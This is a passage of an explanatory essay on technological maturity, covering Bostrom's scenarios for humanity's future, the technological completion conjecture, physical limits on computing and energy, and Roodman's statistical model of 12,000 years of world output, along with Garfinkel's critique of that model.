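Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted the long-run possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Here he used "posthuman" for any of several radical changes in the human condition, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or most people having near-complete control over their own sensory experience. All of these could happen well before technology reached its limits.

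The probability of extinction is very uncertain. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave it at most a 50% chance of surviving the present century. Bostrom cautions that scholars who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. Whatever causes the falls has to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that see it coming, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom doubts that such a finely balanced mechanism would last. Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of ending the pattern, either because people die out or because they reach a posthuman condition. The chance of the pattern surviving 50 cycles is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the chance of it surviving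 100 is 0.6%. The pattern can last forever only if the chance of it ending shrinks fast enough from cycle to cycle. If that chance started at 5% and halved with every cycle, the pattern would have about a 90% chance of never ending.

In a plateau scenario, technology stops advancing for good, either near today's level or somewhat above it. Bostrom finds it implausible that change should stop now, when it is unusually fast. A later halt would need a cause, and he sees no law of physics that would prevent a posthuman condition. A long series of difficult steps would only delay it. A permanent barrier might exist if, for instance, every route required enormously complex systems that engineers could not test in parts or improve by trial and error. Such a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike.

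The same reasoning about small chances applies to a plateau, though less strongly, because a very stable political system could keep technology from advancing. Bostrom therefore expects either extinction or posthumanity over a long enough time. The argument doesn't show which is more likely or when either would happen. It also doesn't require an explosion, since slow growth would eventually reach the same point.

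### The definition of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used technological maturity to distinguish between possible futures. He defined it as "the attainment of capabilities affording a level of economic productivity and control over nature" that is "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved".

The definition concerns capabilities, so a civilization can be mature without using everything it knows how to do. Economic productivity is how much a civilization can produce from given resources. This differs from total output, so a small mature civilization could produce less than a large immature one. Control over nature includes abilities that might never appear in GWP, such as deflecting an asteroid or reversing ageing.

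The words "close to" mean that a civilization can reach technological maturity without finding every last improvement. How close it must come is left vague. A factor of two would hardly matter to the history of the next million years, though it would matter a great deal to an engineer.

The word "feasibly" matters most. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that speed, the computer would have to convert all its mass into energy and would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. The laws of physics may permit this, but probably nobody could build or control such a machine. A feasible maximum has to account for materials, errors and how engineers could get from present tools to the finished device.

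Bostrom doesn't settle whether maturity is measured against what a particular civilization can still achieve or against what a well-placed one could have achieved. On the first reading, a civilization that uses up a resource it needed for some technology lowers its own maximum, and could reach maturity that way. The second reading is more natural and keeps the maximum fixed, but some civilizations may be unable to reach it.

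In the 2013 scheme, an existential catastrophe can prevent humanity from reaching technological maturity, through extinction or through permanent stagnation, which includes both the plateau and recurrent collapse. Reaching maturity does not guarantee a good future, because the scheme also includes catastrophes in which humanity matures in a way that is irremediably bad, or starts well and later ruins its prospects.

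In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if everything went well, and lists capabilities he expects at technological maturity. These include machines that build objects atom by atom, superintelligent AI with precisely designed motives, self-replicating spacecraft, cures for all diseases, the reversal of ageing, conscious digital minds, and precise control over mood and personality. Human nature would become "entirely malleable", and nobody's work would serve a practical purpose. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter digest, explains Bostrom's word "autopotency" as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states.

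The list is closer to the 2003 standard than to the 2013 definition, since it contains things that look possible today. Some of them are disputed. Bostrom himself wrote in 2009 that researchers had not agreed whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and philosophers still disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. The book doesn't give a timetable. An article about it in The Independent puts maturity anywhere from years to millennia away.

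### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's reason for expecting civilization to get near the ceiling is the technological completion conjecture. It states that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The condition rules out extinction, permanent collapse and a permanent end to research. It doesn't require research to be fast or well directed. Tasmania's loss of bone tools is an example of what can happen when the condition fails.

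Bostrom distinguishes a capability from the technologies that provide it. Societies may neglect a line of research for centuries and still gain the capability it would have provided, either because other research produces it indirectly or because better instruments make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The way someone pours affects where the piles build up first, but the box will fill if the pouring continues.

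If this is right, the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. In Bostrom's example, we are very uncertain where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but we know where she will be after five. He recommends investigating which technologies might be possible through what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established physics and computer simulation to study machines that nobody can yet build.

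The sand analogy makes the conjecture look more certain than it is. Sand flows downhill on its own, but research goes where someone is willing to pay for it. Sand can also reach every part of the box. Bostrom accepts that a possible technology might be too difficult for any amount of effort to produce, or that people might always be able to develop a technology but never do so. Either case would make the conjecture false.

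His wording also makes it hard to find a counterexample. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important basic" and applies the idea to all capabilities that physics allows. That version is almost certainly false. Physics allows a machine that could assemble a living copy of a long-extinct beetle, but if the beetle left no DNA, nobody will ever know what to assemble. Bostrom's version avoids this counterexample because nobody would call that capability important or basic. But he doesn't define either word, so a defender could use them to dismiss any exception.

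### Bans, closed paths and excessive costs

Bans threaten the conjecture. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since Scottish researchers cloned a sheep. But a ban on one technology need not block the capability it would provide. American engineers spent several years on Orion, a spacecraft designed to be propelled by nuclear explosions. The test ban treaty of 1963 prohibited such explosions in space, and the project ended two years later, but engineers can still pursue fast travel between planets by other means.

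A ban could keep humanity from a capability permanently only if it covered every technology that provides that capability, applied everywhere and lasted for tens of thousands of years. Competition has usually worked against lasting bans. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade and ideas for over two centuries, until an American fleet forced them to open their ports in 1854. In a shorter chapter also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) writes that this pressure would disappear under a singleton, his term for a world order with one independent agent at the top. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt.

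A world government might have a good reason to ban some technologies. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that a civilization that reaches some level of technology almost certainly gets devastated, for example because anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions. If the hypothesis is true, the civilizations that survive may be those that chose not to develop some technologies.

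Bostrom replies that a system powerful enough to enforce a permanent global ban might transform the human condition so much that it counted as posthuman. This is a good reply to someone who predicts a plateau below posthumanity, but it doesn't support the completion conjecture. A posthuman surveillance state that continued some research and suppressed the rest forever would be a counterexample to the conjecture.

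Early choices might also close off later ones. Bostrom allows for important forks in technological history but expects the branches to meet eventually. They would not meet if a civilization had used up a fuel it needed for the other branch, or set up institutions that nobody could change. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay responding to Bostrom's paper, assumes that having all possible technologies at once would be safe and that only some orders of discovery are dangerous. If so, the order of discovery could greatly affect a civilization's chance of reaching technological maturity.

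Cost is a more ordinary obstacle and may be the most common one. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold. He put the price at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce. Making gold is therefore possible, but it has no effect on the gold supply. Supersonic passenger flight reached the market in 1976, but airlines gave it up in 2003 because too few people would pay for it.

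These cases count against a literal reading on which every possible technology comes into use. They count less against Bostrom's version, which requires only the capability. They still suggest that a mature civilization would leave many things unbuilt. Some would come into use as costs fell, but its resources are finite, and some projects would always have lower priority than better ones.

The conjecture seems most plausible for capabilities, such as longer life and cheaper energy, that many people want, that several technologies could provide and that researchers can approach in small steps. It is much less plausible for capabilities that can be reached by only one route, with no intermediate products and no obvious customer.

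### Where physics sets a ceiling

The idea of technological maturity only makes sense if there are limits to how far technology can improve, and physics suggests that there are. Computing is a clear example because we know the minimum energy needed for one basic step.

A memory cell that stores one bit has two possible states. To erase the bit, a device must put the cell into a standard state, say 0, whatever the cell held before. Two possibilities become one, so the entropy of the cell falls by k·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much in the form of heat. At temperature T, the minimum heat is

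E = k·T·ln 2

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published this result in 1961. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, it gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on roughly 1,000 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 150 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. Seventeen doublings of efficiency would then bring it to the limit, and the decades-long trend of improving efficiency would have to stop.

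Landauer's limit has two loopholes. First, the minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature. Cooling a chip on earth doesn't help, because even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the chip saves. But a computer in deep space could radiate its heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvin, which would cut the minimum a hundredfold. Second, Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Such a computer would have to run slowly to waste little energy, and it would still have to erase bits when it corrected errors. Computing therefore still has a ceiling, but a less definite one than the formula implies.

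The speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, limits every signal and vehicle. Light travels only ten centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz chip. A message to the nearest star and a reply would take about eight and a half years, so a civilization spanning many stars could not respond quickly as a unit with any technology consistent with known physics.

Energy supply is also limited. The sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the earth intercepts less than a billionth of that. Greater efficiency can get more use out of a given supply, but efficiency cannot exceed 100%. The table compares some limits with present technology, using rounded figures.

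| Quantity | Physical limit | Present technology | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of large electric motors | 100% | over 95% | less than 1.06 times |
| Efficiency of silicon solar cells | 29% | just under 28% | about 1.05 times |
| Signal speed in ordinary optical fibre | 300,000 km/s | 200,000 km/s | 1.5 times |
| Human energy use, against sunlight reaching the earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 2 × 10¹³ watts | about 9,000 times |
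| Spacecraft speed | 300,000 km/s | 190 km/s | about 1,600 times |
| Energy per sixteen-bit operation, if it erases a thousand bits | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules | about 150,000 times |

Some technologies are already nearly mature, while others could still improve by several orders of magnitude. A limit on one technology also isn't necessarily a limit on the capability it provides. The 29% limit for solar cells applies to silicon cells, which waste much of the energy in sunlight because they use a single material to absorb light of different colours. Cells that stack several materials have exceeded 45% under concentrated light, and the theoretical limit for an unlimited stack is about 87%, three times the limit for silicon.

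### Technology, growth and the settlement of space

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* equates technological maturity with exponential growth levelling off into an S-curve. Writers often link the two, and often add the settlement of space, as if all three would happen at once. But technology could stop improving and the economy stop growing at different times, and civilization might settle space before or after that, or never.

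An economy can keep growing after its technology stops improving. A civilization that had perfected every design while living on one small planet could still build more copies of its factories, power plants and computers until it ran short of energy, materials or room.

Space would provide more of all three. Bostrom's shorter 2009 chapter describes machines that travel to a planet, build a manufacturing base there and launch more machines like themselves. From outside, this might look like a sphere of technology expanding in all directions at a significant fraction of the speed of light. If the sphere expands at a constant speed through evenly spread resources, its resources grow with the cube of time. Each doubling then takes 26% as long as the expansion has already lasted, which is 260 years after the first 1,000 years and 260,000 years after the first million. With technology unchanged,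 output could keep rising for a very long time, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

Growth can also stop before technology matures. People might have fewer children, or use higher productivity to work less, while medicine and computing keep improving. A civilization could also reach other stars with technology that is good enough but not perfect. Even a mature civilization might be able to reach them and choose to stay home.

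During an explosion, the economy could run out of energy or materials on earth while much technology was still undiscovered, and so reach a limit to growth before reaching technological maturity.

### Whether there is a single maximum

Bostrom's definition refers to "the maximum", which implies that technology has one highest point. This is probably true for any single measure, such as speed or efficiency. Bostrom notes that a finite part of the universe may permit only finitely many configurations. If so, there are finitely many possible machines of a given size, and one of them, or several tied, must be the fastest or the most efficient.

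The machine that is best on one measure is often not the best on another. An ideal heat engine between a source at 900 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/900, or 67%, of the heat into work. To reach that limit it must run infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. In a standard idealized model, the engine that delivers the most power has an efficiency of 1 − √(300/900), or 42%. At best, an engineer can reach a frontier where any gain in efficiency or power reduces the other.

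This is less of a problem for the definition than it first appears, because Bostrom treats technology as information. A tractor is capital, and the technology is the knowledge of how to make one. Ideas are nonrival, so someone who knows how to build the efficient engine can also know how to build the powerful one. A mature civilization could possess every design on the frontier and choose among them as needed. For machines, then, the maximum is the whole frontier, and it makes sense to say a civilization could reach it.

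The reply fails where capabilities contradict each other. No civilization can have both an unbreakable cipher and the ability to read every message. Mathematics and physics determine which of the two is possible, but among rival groups, one group's control over its surroundings often reduces another's. Institutions, which Bostrom counts as technology, cause a similar difficulty. People can know how to run both a world government and a system of independent states, but they can't live under both at once. If some capabilities are available only under one kind of institution, a civilization has to choose which capabilities to have.

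Productivity is also hard to measure because different goods have to be added up in a common unit. Economists use prices, which depend on what people want. Two civilizations with identical knowledge could rank the same technologies differently if one mostly wanted computing and the other mostly wanted land. "Close to the maximum" is therefore best understood as a region near the frontier, within which civilizations could still differ greatly in how they lived and what they could do at a given moment.

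### Could anyone know it had been reached?

Research would produce less and less for a civilization near the technological ceiling, and also for one stuck far below it because of bad institutions, a wrong theory or a lack of researchers. Slow progress alone therefore cannot show how close a civilization is to the ceiling.

Comparing technologies with theoretical limits is a better test, and it already works in some fields. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. Engineers have since designed codes that come within a hundredth of a decibel of his limit, so they know there is almost nothing left to gain on that measure.

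The test is only as reliable as the physical theory it uses. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the sun had almost certainly not been shining for as long as 500 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have powered it for that long. The sun is in fact about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered in 1862. A civilization that judged its own maturity by the physics of that time would have set the upper limit on available energy far too low.

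Some of the physics that sets the limits of technology might always take too many resources to discover. Physicists expect current theories to fail at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁵ times what the largest present collider reaches. A ring-shaped collider that reached this energy with the same kind of magnets would be about 2,500 light-years around, ignoring other difficulties. Experiments that need fewer resources might give the same information, but there is no guarantee that they exist.

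Many fields also have no useful theoretical limit to compare with. Chemists often put the number of possible small drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰. A civilization testing a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10³⁴ years to test them all. It might have strong evidence that its medicines were close to the best possible, such as a long run of searches that found nothing better, but it could not prove this by checking every alternative.

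## 2020: a statistical model of 12,000 years of world output

Bostrom's work leaves open how fast civilization might approach technological maturity. The most thorough attempt to estimate that speed from the historical record is a paper Roodman finished in June 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. He posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but its data end in 2019.

### The outside view

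The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. Someone planning to renovate a kitchen can take an inside view, by adding up the time each step should take, or an outside view, by asking how long other people's renovations took. Kahneman and Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view to an inside one.

An inside view of the world economy starts from what we know about it now. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Many poorer countries are growing quickly, but probably only until they catch up, as Japan did. Roodman accepts that this is a reasonable case for slow growth. For his outside view, he sets these details aside and asks how much the growth rate has changed in the past, given the size of the economy at the time. He thinks comparing the two views might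 be informative, but not that the outside view should override the inside view.

The outside view suits kitchen renovations better than world output, because there are many renovations to compare but only one world economy. The paper's main sample consists of 35 intervals from a single history, which are comparable only if the same rule has governed growth since the Stone Age. An outside view usually lets a forecaster avoid committing to a theory of the case, but this one depends on assuming that such a rule exists.

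### Where the numbers come from

GWP is population multiplied by average income, and Roodman estimated the two separately. His population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas up to 1400, then from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and from the United Nations for the last few years. Maddison also supplied average incomes for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE, the series uses an average income of $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence.

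| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 |
| 1960 | 3,042 | 2,764 | 8,407 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population in this series grows 42-fold, while income per person grows by only 17%. The ancient GWP figures are therefore roughly population multiplied by a constant.

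Roodman filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This probably makes income move in the wrong direction during the Black Death. In his series, average income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the estimates are copied and adjusted from one another. He took more realistic margins of error from a database built for climate research, which puts the uncertainty at ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. He weighted each observation according to its margin, so the oldest figures count about a third as much as the newest.

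### Adding depreciation and chance

The hyperbolic equation produces a perfectly smooth curve. Roodman added two terms to it:

dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·y^(1+B/2)·dW

Here dy is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The term with s is the old equation. When δ is negative, the term with δ represents depreciation, the fixed percentage of productive capacity that the economy loses every year as buildings decay, people die and skills disappear. In the last term, dW takes a new random value at every moment, as likely to be negative as positive, and σ sets the size of these shocks.

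Depreciation creates a threshold. Without shocks, the growth rate is s·y^B + δ, which is zero when

y = (−δ/s)^(1/B)

An economy above this size grows and eventually explodes, while one below it shrinks towards zero. Shocks can push an economy across the threshold in either direction, so its starting size no longer determines the outcome.

They also make the date of any explosion depend on chance. In Roodman's companion article, one of twenty simulated histories explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early one, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and this led to later discoveries.

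He chose the shock term for convenience. The substitution x = y^(−B), which turns the hyperbolic equation into a straight line, turns this one into an equation that financial economists already use. Solving it gives an exact formula for the probability of every possible value at every later date. But B now controls the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, although nothing in economics requires the two to be linked.

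### How the fit works

Starting from the 1700 GWP of $397 billion, the model gives, for any choice of the four numbers s, B, δ and σ, a curve showing how probable each level of GWP is in 1820. The actual figure was $741 billion, and the height of the curve at that point measures how well the four numbers account for this step. The computer repeats the calculation for every step in the series, combines the weighted results, and searches for the four numbers that make the whole history most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

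Kremer's regression compared growth over each interval with population at the start. Roodman objects that this treats the error over a long interval as if it were added at the end. In an accelerating economy, early luck makes the economy larger, which makes it grow faster, so the effect compounds. The possible outcomes over a thousand years therefore have a long tail of very high values. Roodman's equation applies the shocks moment by moment, so it accounts for this compounding however far apart the observations are.

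He checked the method on artificial histories he generated with B set to 0.552. Estimates from a regression like Kremer's had a standard deviation of 0.136 around their average, compared with 0.05 for maximum likelihood estimates, which had almost no bias. The method therefore works well if the equation is true, but the check does not test the equation itself.

### The preferred estimates

Roodman mildly prefers the fit that starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. A version with shocks but no tendency to accelerate fits far worse, and a formal test rejects it decisively. B is well below the 1 that Kremer's simplest model implies, but in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* Roodman argues that this hardly matters, because any value above zero produces a singularity.

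Actual gross world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Roodman called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but joked that this was worth little. The match is unsurprising because he had chosen the parameters to fit this one history, especially since the simulated histories differ by thousands of years in when they take off.

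In half of the simulations, which start from GWP in 2019, GWP reaches infinity by 2047. Error in estimating the four parameters gives that median a standard error of about eight years and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Separately, with the parameters fixed at their published values, chance alone would spread the explosion dates, with nine in ten falling between about 2039 and 2059.

The estimate of B also says something about research. In the theoretical model behind the statistical one, people spend a share of output on improving technology, and a number φ describes how the existing level of technology affects what that spending achieves. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. Roodman derives an approximate link between the two numbers:

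φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

With B = 0.55, φ is about 0.2 (standard error 0.18), which is close to zero, the value at which a given amount of spending always buys the same absolute improvement. He therefore finds no clear sign that ideas have become harder to find over the twelve thousand years.

He also adapts a study of American data by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to his own model, and gets a φ of about −3 for 1930 to 2015. The formula then gives a B of about 0.15, so the model economy would still accelerate, but much more gradually. This result assumes that population, like every other input, still responds to output.

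### How far the date moves

The preferred fit is one of four, and the choice between them affects the date more than it affects the conclusion that growth accelerates.

| Data begin in | Observations after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Probability of no explosion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹ |
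| 1 million BCE | every decade | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ |
| 10,000 BCE | every decade | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Roodman avoids annual figures because they include recessions and recoveries, and a model without business cycles may wrongly treat the recoveries as evidence about long-run growth. He starts in 10,000 BCE because the older figures are mostly guesswork, and because technology may have spread quite differently before people had language, which he dates to 40,000 or 50,000 years ago. Both reasons are sensible, but using annual data delays the median explosion by 19 to 26 years, and those data contain the most detailed evidence of how steady recent growth has been.

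When fitted to the longest data series, which starts in a million BCE, the model implies a 98% chance that humanity's economy would never take off. In 99 simulated histories, the economy exploded in one and dwindled in the rest. Roodman offers two explanations for the mismatch with actual history. Humanity may have been lucky, since only people in a lucky history could write papers about it. Or the model may be seriously incomplete, which he says it surely is.

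Errors in the ancient data matter little if they all run in the same direction. He divided the oldest figure by 2.7, changed later ones by progressively less, and fitted the model again. B fell to 0.49 and the median year moved to 2050. When he multiplied instead of dividing, B was 0.62 and the median year was 2043. These tests do not show what would happen if, say, the figures for 5000 BCE were too high and those for the year 1 too low.

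Roodman also ran the model with DeLong's income estimates in place of his own. DeLong had inferred ancient incomes from a relationship found in modern data, and had multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejected that adjustment because goods had improved before 1800 too. DeLong's series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there for a fair comparison. The median explosion year was 2031 with Roodman's series and 2022 with DeLong's.

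In the same test, the median forecast for the year of the explosion was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. Over those nineteen years, the predicted wait fell by only three years, from 31 to 28.

The date depends even more on which data the model is fitted to. Fitted to population alone, it gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility. He gets 2028 for average income and 2065 for income in France, his proxy for the technological frontier. These dates are inconsistent. GWP is population times average income, so if average income became infinite in 2028, GWP would become infinite then too, not in 2047. The income fits are also poor, because their median histories explode before 6600 BCE when they start from Stone Age incomes.

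### Where the model fails

If the equation were right, the observations would be scattered evenly across the ranges it predicts, and one observation's position in its range would not help predict the next one's. Roodman tested both conditions. The two fits to annual data fail the test for even scatter. The two fits to data at ten-year intervals pass, perhaps only because a small sample makes failures hard to detect. All four fits fail the test for independence.

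When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time using only earlier data, and actual GWP was above the 90th percentile both times. He takes three such results in a row as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Observations since 1960, by contrast, are low relative to the model's predictions, especially the four from 1990 onwards.

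The next table compares actual growth in each period with the rate implied by the preferred fit, given the size of the economy at the start of that period. The implied rates are calculated from the published parameters.

| Period | Model's growth rate at the starting size | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
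| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

These parameters come from the whole series, including the slow recent decades, so actual growth doesn't drop below the model's rate until around 1980. With these parameters too, the observations have moved steadily down the predicted range since 1960. By 2019 the model's rate was 7.1%, while the economy's most recent growth was 2.9%. The 2047 forecast starts from the higher figure because the equation calculates growth from the economy's size, not from its recent growth rate.

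The model's shocks are also too large. At the scale of the 2019 economy, the preferred parameters imply that annual growth varies with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so world output should shrink in about one year in four. In the actual series, it shrank once between 1950 and 2019, by 0.7% in 2009. Fitting the model to the annual data roughly halves the implied shocks, but they are still too large. Roodman had warned that making B control both acceleration and randomness might lead to such errors.

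A model with a single variable also leaves out the Malthusian balance between people and income, so it cannot show how the demographic transition upset that balance. The equation contains only total output, so it treats a billion poor people and a hundred million people with ten times their income as the same economy, with the same prospects for growth. A model needs at least two variables to represent the transition, and Roodman left adding shocks to such a model for later.

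### What the probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ means

In the preferred fit, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This probability is conditional on the fit, so it does not justify overwhelming confidence that an explosion will come.

In the fitted equation, GWP eventually either goes to infinity or decays towards zero. It cannot settle at 2% growth or level off at ten times its present size, so "no explosion" can only mean permanent collapse. In the preferred fit, depreciation outweighs growth once GWP falls below about $69 million, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. The figure of 10⁻⁶⁹ is the probability that ordinary random shocks, as modelled in the equation, shrink the world economy about a millionfold before it explodes.

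Even as an answer to that question, the number is unstable. Its standard error is about fifty times the estimate, and it ranges from 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵³ across the four fits. Minor changes to the data raise or lower it by more than 80 orders of magnitude.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that the equation is correct. The simulations allow for random shocks and for error in the parameters but not, as Roodman notes, for doubt about the model's structure. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the equation will keep describing the world economy, and thinks an explosion has an even chance if it doesn't. Her probability of no explosion is then 5%. Replacing 10⁻⁶⁹ with 10⁻⁶ would barely change her answer, because nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the equation stops holding. Even 90% is generous, given the failed tests and the growth of recent decades.

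### Explosion or collapse

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He cites time lags and the limited flow of energy, and points out that the theory behind his equation leaves out people's choices. In his model, the shares of output that go to consumption, machines, research and children follow fixed rules whatever the conditions. This matters little when growth is steady, but it is a serious defect when output doubles every few months, because people would presumably react.

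To see what limited resources might do, he added them to a simulated economy that already had technology, capital, population and skills. Resources start out plentiful and renew at 0.1% a year, while production uses them up in proportion to output. For a long time the stock of resources grows, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Then output soars, production uses up resources much faster than they renew, and the stock plunges, which drives output to zero.

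The numbers in this simulation are illustrative, and nobody in it responds to scarcity by conserving resources or finding substitutes. Roodman hopes it is unrealistic. But its growth accelerates for centuries without reaching infinity, which answers the common objection that models of accelerating growth must be wrong because they lead to an impossible infinity.

He therefore takes the singularity as a sign of the direction in which output could move. If the long-run pattern continues, output could rise enormously, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. He adds that if AI systems are doing the economic accounts a century from now, they might count the welfare of artificial minds in GWP. Growth could also destroy something it depends on, through environmental damage, war or a technology that goes wrong. Both outcomes fit his main conclusion, that the human system is less stable than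 standard growth theory and the last two centuries suggest.

That conclusion rests on theory as well as on the fit. Roodman shows that when output feeds back into every input, constant positive growth is possible only with special combinations of parameters. He also ran his simulated economy, without resource depletion, from two nearly identical starting points. Population began at 1 in both runs, while the other inputs began at 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second, a difference of 0.3%. The first economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded, and the second dwindled away.

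Jones has proposed population as the input whose independent growth keeps the economy steady, since human reproduction has biological limits. Roodman replies that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate. This is a good objection, but the same figures fit poorly with Roodman's own model. In his simulated explosion, population soars along with everything else, whereas US population growth slowed as the country became richer.

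## The dispute over whether the trend is real and whether it has ended

In Roodman's model, growth over twelve thousand years follows a single rule: the larger the economy, the faster it grows. Some critics reply that data for the distant past are too poor to reveal such a rule, and that a few separate jumps in growth fit the data at least as well. Others accept the rule for most of history but think it stopped applying around 1960.

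### Garfinkel's challenge

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argued against the ancient evidence for the trend in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020). He tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, according to which the growth rate of world output tended to rise in proportion to output from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The alternative was that growth sped up in a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, rather than continuing an older trend.

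Growth was slow in 5000 BC and fast in 1950 on either view. A regression that covers the whole period will therefore find that growth rises with size, whichever view is right. Only the centuries before the Industrial Revolution can separate the two, so Garfinkel fitted the equation

growth rate of P = a·P^b

to estimates of world population P that stop at 1700. The exponent b is the scale effect. Its confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth, and excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simplest model.

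Garfinkel gave this result little weight because he thought the estimates were too unreliable to support a conclusion either way. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel therefore turned to archaeological evidence, which did not depend on historians' guesses. Radiocarbon dating gives the age of organic remains such as charcoal and bone. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated finds from each century roughly tracks a region's population. In several regions these counts rise quickly within one millennium, which the archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel considered such data better grounded than the global estimates, and at least weak evidence against steady acceleration.

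Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, was not persuaded. The bursts come at different times in different places, and continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation would also produce bursts. A change in how people live can also change how many datable objects they leave behind, even if the population stays the same. Garfinkel conceded that archaeologists might be dating "intensive" farming by the population growth it is supposed to explain. He put the chance that the radiocarbon data were nearly useless for this question at about one in three, and thought the other datasets were probably useless.

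Garfinkel's remaining criticism was of Kremer's explanation that populations grow because people invent things. His reading on the history of agriculture suggested that much of the growth came from clearing land, spreading and improving existing crops, and accumulating draft animals. Larger populations may have helped with all of these, but this is a different process from inventors having ideas that everyone can use.

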